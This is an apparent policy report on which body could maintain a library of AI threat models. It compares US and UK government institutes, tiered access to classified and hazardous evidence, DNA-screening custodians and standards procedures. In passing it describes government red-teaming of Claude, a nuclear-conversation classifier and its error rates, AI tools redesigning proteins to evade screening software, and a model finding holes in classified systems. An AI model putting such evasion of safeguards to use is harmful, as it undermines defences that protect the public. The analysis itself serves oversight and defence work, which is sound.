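UK AISI has far more money. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, says that it received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Transformer estimates that the British institute has almost six times the US centre's funding and more than three times its staff. (The Associated Press puts the funding gap at about eight to one, because it leaves out the American loan.)

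The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department and has no statute of its own, so ministers could redirect it without a vote in Parliament. They already changed its focus once, in February 2025, when the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

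Ministers announced this change publicly and had to defend it, so it passes the test of democratic direction. In a library, however, an entry on mass discrimination by AI hiring systems might have disappeared in 2025 and returned after the next election, even though the evidence for it had not changed. It would be better to keep such an entry and mark it as outside the government's current priorities.

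Several UK AISI researchers helped write *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which shows how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The developer starts with risk models of possible attacks, uses them to choose test tasks that stand in for the dangerous steps, and connects the results to the original risk. A library could reuse this method for the water-utility entry. But the template is a worked illustration, and UK AISI does not appear to maintain a public collection of threat models.

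#### Access by permission

No British law gives UK AISI a right to test frontier models. It depends on companies for access, and in September 2026 it became clear that this access also depends on the US government. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

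UK AISI did not receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to a set of American organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. In October the Trump administration withdrew its request about Britain's testing of AI models, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* later confirmed that the institute again had access to major American models before release.

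The dispute lasted only a few weeks, but a custodian in the same position could lose its evidence just when an entry needed revision. The water-utility entry's estimate of how much a new model helps the group would be affected most.

### Independent from whom?

People who call a government institute independent usually mean that companies do not own it. The library's custodian would also need some independence from ministers and from its country's interests. The ratings below are judgements based on the two institutes' records.

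| Independence from | US centre | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Fairly good: it sells no models, but companies choose whether to submit theirs | Fairly good, for the same reasons |
| Ministers | Poor: the White House has removed a director and stopped publication | Uncertain: ministers have few legal limits on their control but have allowed it to publish |
| National interest | Poor: its mandate includes defending American technology against foreign regulation | Mixed: Britain wants influence and exports from AI testing, and relies on American models |

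National interest can affect an entry even if nobody gives an improper order. The US centre has assessed Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, but NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the centre has revealed little about its methods. Even if the assessments are accurate, a Chinese developer would have reason to doubt a library kept by a body whose mandate is to protect American technology, especially if the developer couldn't check the calculations.

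Britain has fewer large AI developers to protect, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But the parliamentary committee hoped that British expertise in AI testing could support a world-beating export industry. That gives Britain a commercial reason to earn trust, which is helpful, but perhaps also a reason to avoid upsetting the American companies whose models it tests.

#### Would a state list threats from its own conduct?

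Governments can also misuse AI. A security service could use AI agents to monitor political opponents or disrupt another country's water supply. The water-utility entry could easily have a version in which the attacker is a hostile foreign state, but UK AISI seems very unlikely to publish one in which the attacker is Britain.

Officials might have defensible reasons to leave such an entry out, since it could reveal what their agencies can do. They would also want to avoid embarrassment. The executive order behind NIST AI 800-1 asked for guidelines on AI except where it formed part of a national security system, so the request did not cover the state's own most sensitive uses. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration's emphasis on security and secrecy was overshadowing risks to privacy and civil rights.

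States sometimes publish criticism of themselves. The US Government Accountability Office, for example, questioned whether industry pressure had softened the threat model for nuclear plants. But that office works for Congress, and the regulator it criticised belongs to the executive branch. A custodian that answered to a legislature might therefore be more willing to include threats from ministers' own agencies.

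Leaving out governments' names would help here too. An entry about "an attacker with a large budget and the legal power to demand telephone records" would cover many security services without accusing any of them. A state custodian could still reject such an entry by claiming that the threat was too unlikely, so it should have to publish its reasons.

### The case for staying close to power

Some people think the US centre's move towards the White House could bring it more prominence and money. This argument is serious because the centre did not gain influence from its distance from the White House. It tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government imposed export controls in June, but Transformer found that its work seemed to have little effect on the decision. In July it was not among the agencies named as participants in Gold Eagle, a White House programme to coordinate reports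 of software vulnerabilities. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed why the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions.

UK AISI gives this argument more support. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as the institute's interim director. The institute works with other parts of government, such as the National Cyber Security Centre. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none from the US centre.

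Closeness to ministers does not always silence an institute. British ministers have treated UK AISI's public work as an asset, while American officials treated the centre's publications as something to control. UK AISI's openness may therefore depend on ministers continuing to see its public work as an asset. There is no sign yet that closeness has brought the American centre more money, as its annual allocation was still $10 million in November.

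The library's custodian needs less influence than an institute that advises on urgent decisions, such as whether a president should block a model. But it does have to convince developers, foreign governments and the public that the people making those decisions didn't rewrite the library's entries. An institute could send advisers to ministers while giving a separate team the final say over the library.

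### Possible safeguards

#### A law and a fixed term

A statute would make it harder for a new government to abolish or repurpose the custodian. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, argued in January 2026 that it was unhealthy for each administration to create a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Kratsios agreed that Congress should make the centre permanent, but wanted it to concentrate on standards. A permanent centre with that mandate might have no authority to maintain the library.

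One American bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would put the centre's existing work into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The larger sum would be very useful, but Congress would still have to appropriate it. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that Britain had no comprehensive AI law by September 2026.

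Legal status alone is not enough, since the American nuclear regulator also had statutory powers. A statute for the library would need to specify who can edit an entry and forbid ministers from giving private instructions about evidence.

It could also give the director a fixed term of, say, six years, with removal only for serious misconduct or inability to do the job. This would have protected Burns if his past employer was the only objection to him. American courts might reject such protection, as the Supreme Court did in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) for the single head of a powerful regulator. An institute that only maintains threat models has a better case, because it exercises much less executive power. A government could also use the fixed term to install a loyal director just before losing an election.

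#### A duty to publish

The law could require the custodian to publish each revision within 30 days, or announce that it had withheld one and give the general reason. For a sensitive edit to the water-utility entry, the custodian might disclose only that the estimated chance of success had changed and that the details could help attackers. A legislative committee with the right clearances could then check whether the explanation was true.

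Under this duty, officials could still have withheld the US centre's assessments in June, but they would have had to do so openly and one assessment at a time. The duty should also cover instructions from ministers, so that the change log would record a legitimate change to a severity cut-off and name the minister who ordered it.

#### Joint custody by several states

Several institutes could each keep a full copy of the library and agree that no government could remove an entry alone. Suppose each of five institutes has a 20% chance in a given year that its government will try to suppress an entry. If removal takes three of the five, and the governments act independently, the chance of removal falls from 20% with a single institute to about 6%. The 20% figure is invented, and the real protection would be weaker because governments often influence one another. For example, the White House's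 request in September affected a British institute's access to models.

Governments could build on the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members have published a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI and run several rounds of joint tests. One round tested AI agents in several languages for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber abilities. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

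Agreeing on a test across languages and countries is good preparation for agreeing on a threat model. But the network does not appear to have produced a shared set of threat models, or a rule for deciding whose version prevails. The members would also have to decide what happens when one of them leaves. If the American government withdrew, the others could keep the public entries, but they might lose the restricted evidence behind them and the cooperation of the companies that supplied it.

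## Access to classified and hazardous information

A custodian can maintain an entry only if it can obtain the underlying evidence and keep the dangerous parts from spreading. Governments seem to have an advantage where that evidence is a state secret. But much of the sensitive material in a library of threat models would not be a state secret, and a company or nonprofit could obtain some of it more easily than a government could.

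### Four kinds of restricted information

The water-utility entry could draw on all four kinds.

| Kind | Example for the entry | Usual holders | What governs it | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified | Intelligence that a criminal group is studying utilities | Government agencies and their cleared contractors | Secrecy laws and security clearances | A government institute; others only with the government's permission |
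| Hazardous but unclassified | A detailed account of how an intrusion could proceed | Researchers, security firms, utilities, developers | A patchwork of export controls, publication policies and private agreements | Any custodian the holders trust |
| Commercially confidential | Logs of how customers use an AI agent; a utility's network plans | Developers and utilities | Trade-secret and privacy law, contracts | Whoever the company agrees to tell, or a regulator with legal powers |
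| Details of unreleased models | Early test results for next month's AI agent | The developer and a few outside testers | Mostly voluntary testing agreements | Government institutes and some private evaluators |

The main US order on classification, issued in 2009, covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A threat model that a biologist writes from published papers is therefore not classified, however alarming it is. Nuclear weapons are an exception. The US government reads the Atomic Energy Act as restricting information about their design no matter who works it out, so a nonprofit could get into legal trouble over a nuclear entry without ever seeing a classified document.

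The public may have a right to request hazardous information that a government holds but has not classified. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the US Supreme Court ruled that the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for internal personnel matters did not allow the Navy to withhold maps of explosives hazards at one of its bases. The Court left open whether other exemptions applied. Still, a government custodian might have to classify a detailed entry to keep it from the public, which would also keep it from most developers. A private nonprofit has no such duty to release its files.

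Sharing commercial secrets can raise a different legal issue, antitrust. Belfield (2025) argues in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* that a company can give sensitive information to the public or a government without raising antitrust concerns, but that sharing it privately with chosen competitors may raise them. Belfield suggests sending it through a third party or a government process instead. A consortium is closest to the companies, so it may need to take more legal care than an outsider would when handling their plans and costs.

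One document can contain several kinds of sensitive information. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is the public version of a longer internal report on how the company prevents misuse of its models for weapons. According to Anthropic, the internal version has more detail on sensitive company information, information that could help attackers, and unfinished analysis. A library could require a label giving the reason for each omission, so readers would know whether it protected the public or the company.

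### Does the library need a government custodian?

The argument that the library's custodian must be a government has three premises: entries on the worst threats depend on classified information, a custodian must hold the information its entries depend on, and only a government can hold classified information.

The last premise is nearly true. Private contractors hold classified material, but the government chooses them and can withdraw their clearances. Thurnherr and colleagues note that some people in industry can get clearances. They add that large-scale work with classified material is difficult in the private sector, and impossible with the most sensitive material in some fields.

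The worst threats may not all depend on secrets. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overestimating the need for security clearances, and say that a large proportion of the work of developing biological evaluations doesn't require one. For example, an evaluator without a clearance can test how well an AI model explains laboratory methods or helps someone fix a failed experiment. They give examples but don't measure the proportion. Some of the remaining work could also matter most, if intelligence agencies know of an attacker or a method that nobody else has thought of. Still, their point is enough to reject the claim that all work on biological threats should be kept secret within government.

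The second premise is the weakest, because a custodian can often use a conclusion drawn from secret evidence without holding the evidence. Two American projects, an interagency taskforce and a partnership on nuclear safeguards, show that a government can contribute a lot while disclosing little of its secret material.

#### The TRAINS taskforce

In November 2024 the US centre set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce to bring together the government's scattered specialists. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members:

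- the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

The US centre chairs the taskforce, which by May 2026 included people from more than ten agencies. Their job is to develop new tests, assess risks together and red-team AI models (attack them to find weaknesses) in fields such as nuclear security, biology and critical infrastructure.

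A group like this would be very good at improving the water-utility entry. CISA works with utilities on their defences, the NSA follows foreign hackers, and the US centre tests AI agents. A nonprofit would have a hard time getting all three to share what they know.

The centre also has unusually good access to AI models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments. Developers often provide versions with some or all safeguards removed, so testers can see what the underlying model can do. Specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through TRAINS.

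By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST did not report in its announcement how many evaluations used classified information or whether any changed a threat model. The centre stopped publishing its assessments the following month.

#### The nuclear-safeguard partnership

The partnership between Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for America's nuclear stockpile, produced something that people without clearances could use. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) quotes an NNSA official who called the agency's expertise "uniquely situated" to support tests of whether AI models could produce dangerous nuclear information. This is hard to dispute, because a private company cannot lawfully collect nuclear secrets to test whether its chatbot can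 reveal them.

Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how the two sides worked around this:

1. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment.
2. The agency wrote a list of signs that a conversation might concern nuclear weapons development, at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with the company.
3. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones.
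4. The company generated hundreds of artificial test prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency.
5. The agency checked whether the classifier's verdicts were right, and Anthropic made improvements.

Because the prompts were artificial, the agency did not have to reveal its secrets and Anthropic did not have to hand over its users' conversations.

In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged no harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%. These are the company's own figures, and they imply that roughly three-quarters of the prompts were dangerous. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts, so only about 80 may have been harmless. Even with no false alarms on 80 prompts, the classifier could still wrongly flag up to about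 4% of harmless prompts in general.

Even a small error rate matters when dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 conversations about nuclear topics are dangerous, and the classifier catches about 95 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would then flag 999 harmless conversations. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East. A second system that reviewed several flagged conversations together correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test queries from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

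Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic began the project with a limited share of Claude's traffic. Anthropic also promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so other developers could build similar tools. The project is good evidence that a government can turn secret knowledge into something a company can use, but weaker evidence that the result is complete, because nobody outside the agency can see which signs it left off the list.

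The partnership also depended on good relations with the government. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military uses (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying afterward that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company. Anthropic could presumably keep using the list it already had, but would need the NNSA's help to update it. A library that relied on one government for its nuclear entries would have the same problem.

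### What secrecy costs

An entry that outsiders cannot read may contain a mistake they would have noticed. An American programme for testing AI models' hacking abilities shows how this can happen, and how material can be kept secret unnecessarily.

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It created a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and set up voluntary government testing before release. According to Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*, the Treasury secretary and the directors of the NSA and CISA develop the benchmark and the threshold, with advice from several other officials. The NSA's director then decides which models cross the threshold.

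The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The article proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by MITRE, which maintains the ATT&CK catalogue. These centres have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't need money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

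This would also be a useful check on a library's classified entries. But these centres rely on the agencies they would be checking, and the article counts their existing relationships with those agencies as an advantage. They would be well protected from capture by AI companies but not from pressure by the government.

The White House finished its AI testing framework by August. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and that the White House kept the framework itself private even though it was unclassified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so the companies facing the tests knew more about the rules than the public, whom the tests were supposed to protect.

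CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that in September the framework was still unpublished, and that neither the government nor the companies had to release results or even say whether they had taken part. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four agencies for the unclassified records. In TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a White House spokesperson replies that the government need not broadcast everything unclassified. That is true, but the government could have given a specific reason for withholding the participation rules, which seem much less dangerous to release than the tests.

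Secrecy also makes it hard to establish basic facts. US intelligence agencies and Anthropic tested the company's Mythos model on classified government systems in 2026. Citing the head of the NSA, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing in June that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. But an unnamed official said the model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours and did not necessarily exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*.

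Finding a weakness and breaking in are different stages of an attack. An author writing the water-utility entry would give the AI agent a much better chance of success if they believed the senator than if they believed the official. Anyone without a clearance has no good way to decide which of them to believe.

### Why harmless items can be dangerous together

Combining public documents that are harmless individually saves an attacker some research, and may reveal a connection that no single document contains. For example, a planning notice shows where a utility is building a pumping station, a job advertisement mentions the software its engineers use, and a supplier's press release announces a new contract.

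Under the 2009 order on classification, American officials can classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the standard for secrecy. The best-known dispute over this kind of material arose in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article about the hydrogen bomb. The writer said he had relied on public sources and interviews. A judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The dispute shows that governments take the danger of such compilations seriously but may be unable to contain it.

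A library of threat models could give attackers new information even if its facts are easy to find with a search engine or an AI model, because it adds expert judgement to those facts. Attackers could use the estimated odds for each route to a harm to learn which routes specialists think are most likely to work. They could also use the list of gaps in the evidence to learn where defenders are looking least.

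Checking each entry by itself is therefore not enough. A library with 100 entries has 4,950 possible pairs, too many for reviewers to examine closely after every edit. A custodian could instead group entries that share a target or a technique and check those together. It could also limit bulk downloads of the restricted versions and record who opens them. None of this would stop a patient reader with a good memory, so the most dangerous details should stay out of the library unless a test or safeguard needs them.

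### Splitting one entry into tiers

Tiered access means keeping several versions of an entry, with more detail for readers who have had more vetting. The water-utility entry could have three versions. The percentages below are part of the invented example from earlier.

| | Public summary | Vetted version | Classified annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Anyone | Named staff at developers, evaluators and utilities who have signed an agreement | People with security clearances who need the information |
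| Attacker | About five people with little skill and modest funds | Also the kinds of help such groups have bought in past incidents | Intelligence about actual groups |
| Stages | Five broad stages, and how each depends on the others | Enough detail to build a test on a simulated network | Known weaknesses at particular utilities |
| Chance of success | 5–15% without the AI agent, 20–40% with it | 10% without, 30% with, and an estimate for each stage | Any correction based on secret evidence |
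| Damage | Several days of disrupted service across a region | Estimates for different types of plant | Effects on military bases or other sensitive sites |
| Sources | Published research and a general description of the rest | Restricted tests and incident reports | Intelligence reports |

The annex may be empty for many entries. A custodian should say so publicly, since readers might otherwise assume that secret evidence supports every number.

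#### What a developer without clearance could do

A developer with the vetted version could do nearly everything the library is for. It could build a simulated network, give an AI agent the criminal group's resources, and test whether the agent gets from the first stage to the important systems. It could compare the result with the baseline, set a threshold, and report which version of the entry it used. It could also challenge an estimate by submitting its own results.

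A company that had not passed vetting, such as a small developer of open-weight models, could still use the public summary. It would have to design its own test, and its results would be harder to compare with other companies'. But it would know which kind of attacker to consider, which stage to concentrate on and roughly how much help from the model would be worrying.

Neither company could evaluate a correction that came from the annex. Suppose intelligence agencies learn that criminal groups can already buy help that gives them a 20% chance of success. The custodian raises the baseline from 10% to 20% and tells readers only that classified evidence supports the change. An AI agent that brings the chance to 30% would no longer double it, so under the earlier threshold the agent would go from dangerous to acceptable for reasons the public cannot examine.

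The change might be right, but a company or minister who wanted an easier test would want the same change. A sensible rule would let the custodian make a test stricter based on secret evidence alone, but require a second cleared body to confirm any change that makes it easier. That would sometimes leave a test too strict for a while, and developers might refuse legitimate requests from people who defend water systems. This seems better than letting the custodian relax a safety test based on secret evidence with no independent check.

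#### How an outsider could check that the tiers agree

An outsider cannot compare the public summary with an annex directly. Several indirect checks are possible, and none needs new technology.

The simplest check is an audit. A reviewer with clearance, who works for neither the author nor the custodian, reads all three versions and publishes a short statement about each field. For example, the statement might confirm that the restricted estimate of the chance of success falls inside the public range. Auditing a random sample would save time. If 5 of 50 entries had mismatched tiers, an audit of 10 random entries would have about a 69% chance of finding at least one of them.

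Publishing a hash could let people check whether somebody had secretly rewritten the restricted version of an entry. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a document, and it changes completely if anyone alters the text. The custodian would publish the hash on the day it approved the entry. When the document became public years later, anyone could compute the hash again and see whether it matched. The custodian should add random text to the document before computing the hash, or people could guess the contents of a short document and test their guesses against the hash. A match would prove that the document hadn't changed, but not that it was accurate.

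Outsiders could also compare results from the two tiers. One team would test 20 AI models using the vetted version, while a cleared team tested the same models with the annex. If the teams reached the same verdict on 19 models, the tiers would probably match closely enough for practical purposes. If they disagreed on eight, the vetted version would be missing something important. The NNSA did something similar when it checked the classifier's verdicts against its own without revealing the secret knowledge it had used.

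### The lists behind DNA screening

For years, many companies that make DNA to order have compared requested sequences with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms before filling an order. Defenders everywhere need such a list, but a complete and well-explained one could also help an attacker. The industry has tried several kinds of custodian for these lists.

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) is an industry body founded in 2009. Its members follow a common, public protocol for checking both orders and customers, and they screen against a shared database of regulated pathogens. The database draws on published government lists, such as the American list of the most tightly controlled pathogens and toxins, so elected governments have some influence over what it covers. But the consortium can bind only its members, and a customer can order from a company that never joined.

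The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit launched in Geneva in 2024, offers free, open-source screening software. A small company can use it without joining an industry group. Because the code is open, critics can inspect how it works, but so can attackers.

IBBIS also controls access to more sensitive material. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that some screening software no longer recognised them. The team worked with software makers on a fix, which caught most of the redesigned sequences but not all. It published the general findings and gave IBBIS control of the hazardous data and code. People who want access must say who they are and what they plan to do, and a panel of experts reviews their requests.

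This is the closest working example of the vetted tier. The material was hazardous but unclassified, and a nonprofit took custody of it without an intelligence agency's involvement. But it is only one collection, and a panel can misjudge a stranger's intentions. A library would have to handle many more requests, some from competitors and some from countries whose institutions its panel does not know.

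Another system, SecureDNA, uses encryption to compare an order with a hazard list without showing either side the other's data. A library could borrow the idea by running a restricted test on a developer's model and returning only the score. That works for measuring a model's abilities but less well for building safeguards, because engineers can't easily defend against a scenario they are not allowed to read.

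### What developers should disclose, and to whom

A custodian also has to learn about new AI models before its entries become outdated. Belfield considers what companies could disclose before they begin training a model, as part of a discussion of the commitments that sixteen companies made in Seoul. Those commitments include giving trusted bodies, such as the companies' home governments, the details they cannot publish. The last column below is an inference about how a library could use each item.

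| Information | Reason for limiting it | Use to a library |
|---|---|---|
| Dates when training will start and end | Competitors could change their own plans | Scheduling revisions and outside tests |
| Computing power used | Reveals costs and likely performance | Estimating how much stronger the model will be |
| Description of the training data, such as whether it includes biological sequences | Companies treat their data as an advantage | Choosing which entries to review |
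| Expected abilities and whether the model may approach a risk threshold | Reveals performance to competitors | Deciding which entries are most urgent |
| Security measures | Could reveal weaknesses to attackers | Judging whether criminals could steal the model |
| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Belfield gives no specific objection | Judging how much weight to give the test results |

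Belfield leaves most of these trade-offs open, since the Seoul commitments call for weighing commercial harm against public benefit case by case. But for security measures, Belfield sketches two tiers of disclosure. A company would tell the public whether its protection is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell governments its exact security level and the steps it takes to maintain that level.

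The items are also more useful together because a custodian could compare them without seeing the model. For example, it could question a company that reported a huge increase in computing power but predicted hardly any improvement in its model. Belfield argues that the burden would be small because companies already have the information. This is plausible, except perhaps for an honest prediction of the model's abilities.

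*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) covers a later stage, after somebody has found a dangerous ability. It proposes a clearinghouse that would collect reports from developers and independent researchers, and pass the important ones to agencies and companies that could prepare defences before the public found out. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where researchers often report a software flaw privately so the maker has time to fix it.

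In one of their examples, a developer finds a new hacking ability in a model before release. The developer and the government then use it to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. A report of such a discovery would be a strong reason to revise the water-utility entry, although the custodian might have to delay the public version until utilities had fixed the weaknesses.

O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to place the clearinghouse inside the US government. But they suggest that a nongovernmental body such as the Frontier Model Forum could lead efforts to agree on common terms if NIST does not. Many of the experts they interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous abilities were too vague. Companies might then send too many reports to avoid liability, or too few if they feared a report would fall outside legal protections. A library could reduce the vagueness by giving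 companies specific attackers and stages of attack to refer to in their reports.

The proposal relied partly on reporting rules in an executive order that Trump later repealed. Under the 2026 order, developers may choose to give the government early access to their most capable models. NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) quotes the order's terms, which include nondisclosure requirements and protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. These terms probably encourage companies to take part, but they could also stop a government institute from sharing what it learned with a separate custodian, unless the agreement allowed this from the start.

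### Which custodian can get what?

The judgements below assume a typical body of each kind with enough money for secure computers and staff to vet readers.

| Custodian | Classified | Hazardous but unclassified | Commercially confidential | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry consortium | Only what a government agrees to share | Good for what its members know | Best for its members' information, within antitrust limits | Possible, but members may not want rivals to see their models |
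| Government institute | Best, for its own country's secrets | Good, though public-records laws can complicate storage | Good if companies agree or a law requires it | Best so far, through voluntary agreements |
| Standards body | Very poor, since its committees include companies and foreign delegates | Poor, since its purpose is to issue shared documents | Poor | Very poor |
| Independent nonprofit | Only with cleared staff and approved premises | Good, as IBBIS shows | Depends on a contract with each company | Some evaluators have it, by contract |

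Handling secrets requires approved computer systems as well as clearances. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that the NNSA has only now authorised its first cloud system for secret and restricted nuclear data, built with Amazon Web Services. The agency's head, Brandon Williams, said that it could no longer accept purchasing cycles of five to seven years. If America's nuclear weapons agency finds it difficult to set up such systems, a nonprofit with a few dozen staff should not volunteer to store classified annexes.

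Only a government institute could realistically keep those annexes, and each government would probably insist on keeping its own. That is a strong reason to give government institutes this one tier, which only some entries have. They have no comparable advantage in keeping the public summaries, and they may be a worse choice than a nonprofit for the vetted versions, because developers would have to send their most sensitive evidence to a foreign government.

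## Standards bodies and the speed of revision

Standards bodies have long experience of getting rival companies and countries to agree on a text. They are badly placed to keep secrets, but much of the library could be public. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), work worldwide, while CEN and CENELEC are the main European bodies. Standards bodies take years to reach agreement, and parts of an entry on AI agents can become outdated in months.

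### How ISO and IEC make a standard

ISO/IEC (2026) set out the procedure below in a joint rulebook. Each country has one vote, cast by its national standards body. Bodies that have signed up to work actively on a committee are its participating members.

| Stage | What happens | Official timing | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body, a committee or certain partner organisations propose a standard | 12-week vote, or 8 if the chair shortens it | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote; at least four or five must also supply experts |
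| Drafting | Experts write a working draft | No fixed length | The experts, by consensus |
| Committee | Members comment on successive drafts | 8 to 16 weeks per draft; the chair can skip this stage | The chair, who judges whether there is consensus |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
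| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text, usually because it has changed since the enquiry | 6 weeks | Same majorities as at enquiry |
| Publication | Staff correct errors and release the standard | Up to 6 weeks | ISO or IEC staff |

ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, although a committee can get one extension of up to a year. ISO's planning charts show tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months, counted from the day members accept the proposal. The 24- and 36-month tracks differ mainly in drafting time, because translation, voting, comments and editing take about a year in both.

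A draft that needed no committee stage and no technical changes could get through the votes and publication in about 26 weeks, not counting the time needed to write it.

Updating a standard isn't much easier. A committee can start a revision whenever it likes, but the new text has to go through drafting, enquiry and publication again. An amendment changes only part of the text but follows the same steps, and after two amendments the committee must produce a new edition. Staff can correct mistakes through a simpler process, but the rules specifically exclude using it to update outdated information. If the AI agent in the water-utility entry improved and its chance of success rose from 30% to 50%, the custodian would need an amendment.

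#### The European version

CEN and CENELEC also hold a public enquiry and then, in most cases, a formal vote. Each country's vote is weighted by population, according to ITS Standards' *How we work*. The slowest documents are harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests in support of a law and then lists in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers.

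CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity* gives an average of 6.1 years from request to listing in 2024. The Commission took 1.7 years to issue a request, drafting took 3.1 years (or 4.4 for standards based on ISO or IEC work), and publication and listing took another 1.2. The two organisations say they are responsible for only about half of the total, though they have an interest in saying so. As a useful comparison, they report that European standards that don't go through the Commission's extra checks take about 2.6 years to draft.

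CEN-CENELEC and the European Commission are both trying to speed up standard-setting. CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process* describes four-week votes from late 2026 and, from early 2027, direct publication of drafts that pass the enquiry without technical changes. In October 2026, the Commission proposed reforms that would cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Even four years is longer than ChatGPT had been available when the Commission made its proposal.

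### Faster kinds of document

Standards bodies also publish documents that need less agreement.

| Document | How it wins approval | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Technical Specification | An 8-week vote with a two-thirds majority, after a vote on the proposal | First review within five years |
| Publicly Available Specification | An 8-week vote with a simple majority | Six years at most |
| International Workshop Agreement | Consensus at an open workshop, which the organisers announce at least 90 days ahead; no national vote | Six years at most |
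| Standard as a database | A vote on each requested change | No fixed period |

CEN and CENELEC have their own workshop agreements, which can consist of computer code as well as text (CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC Guide 29:2024* (2024)).

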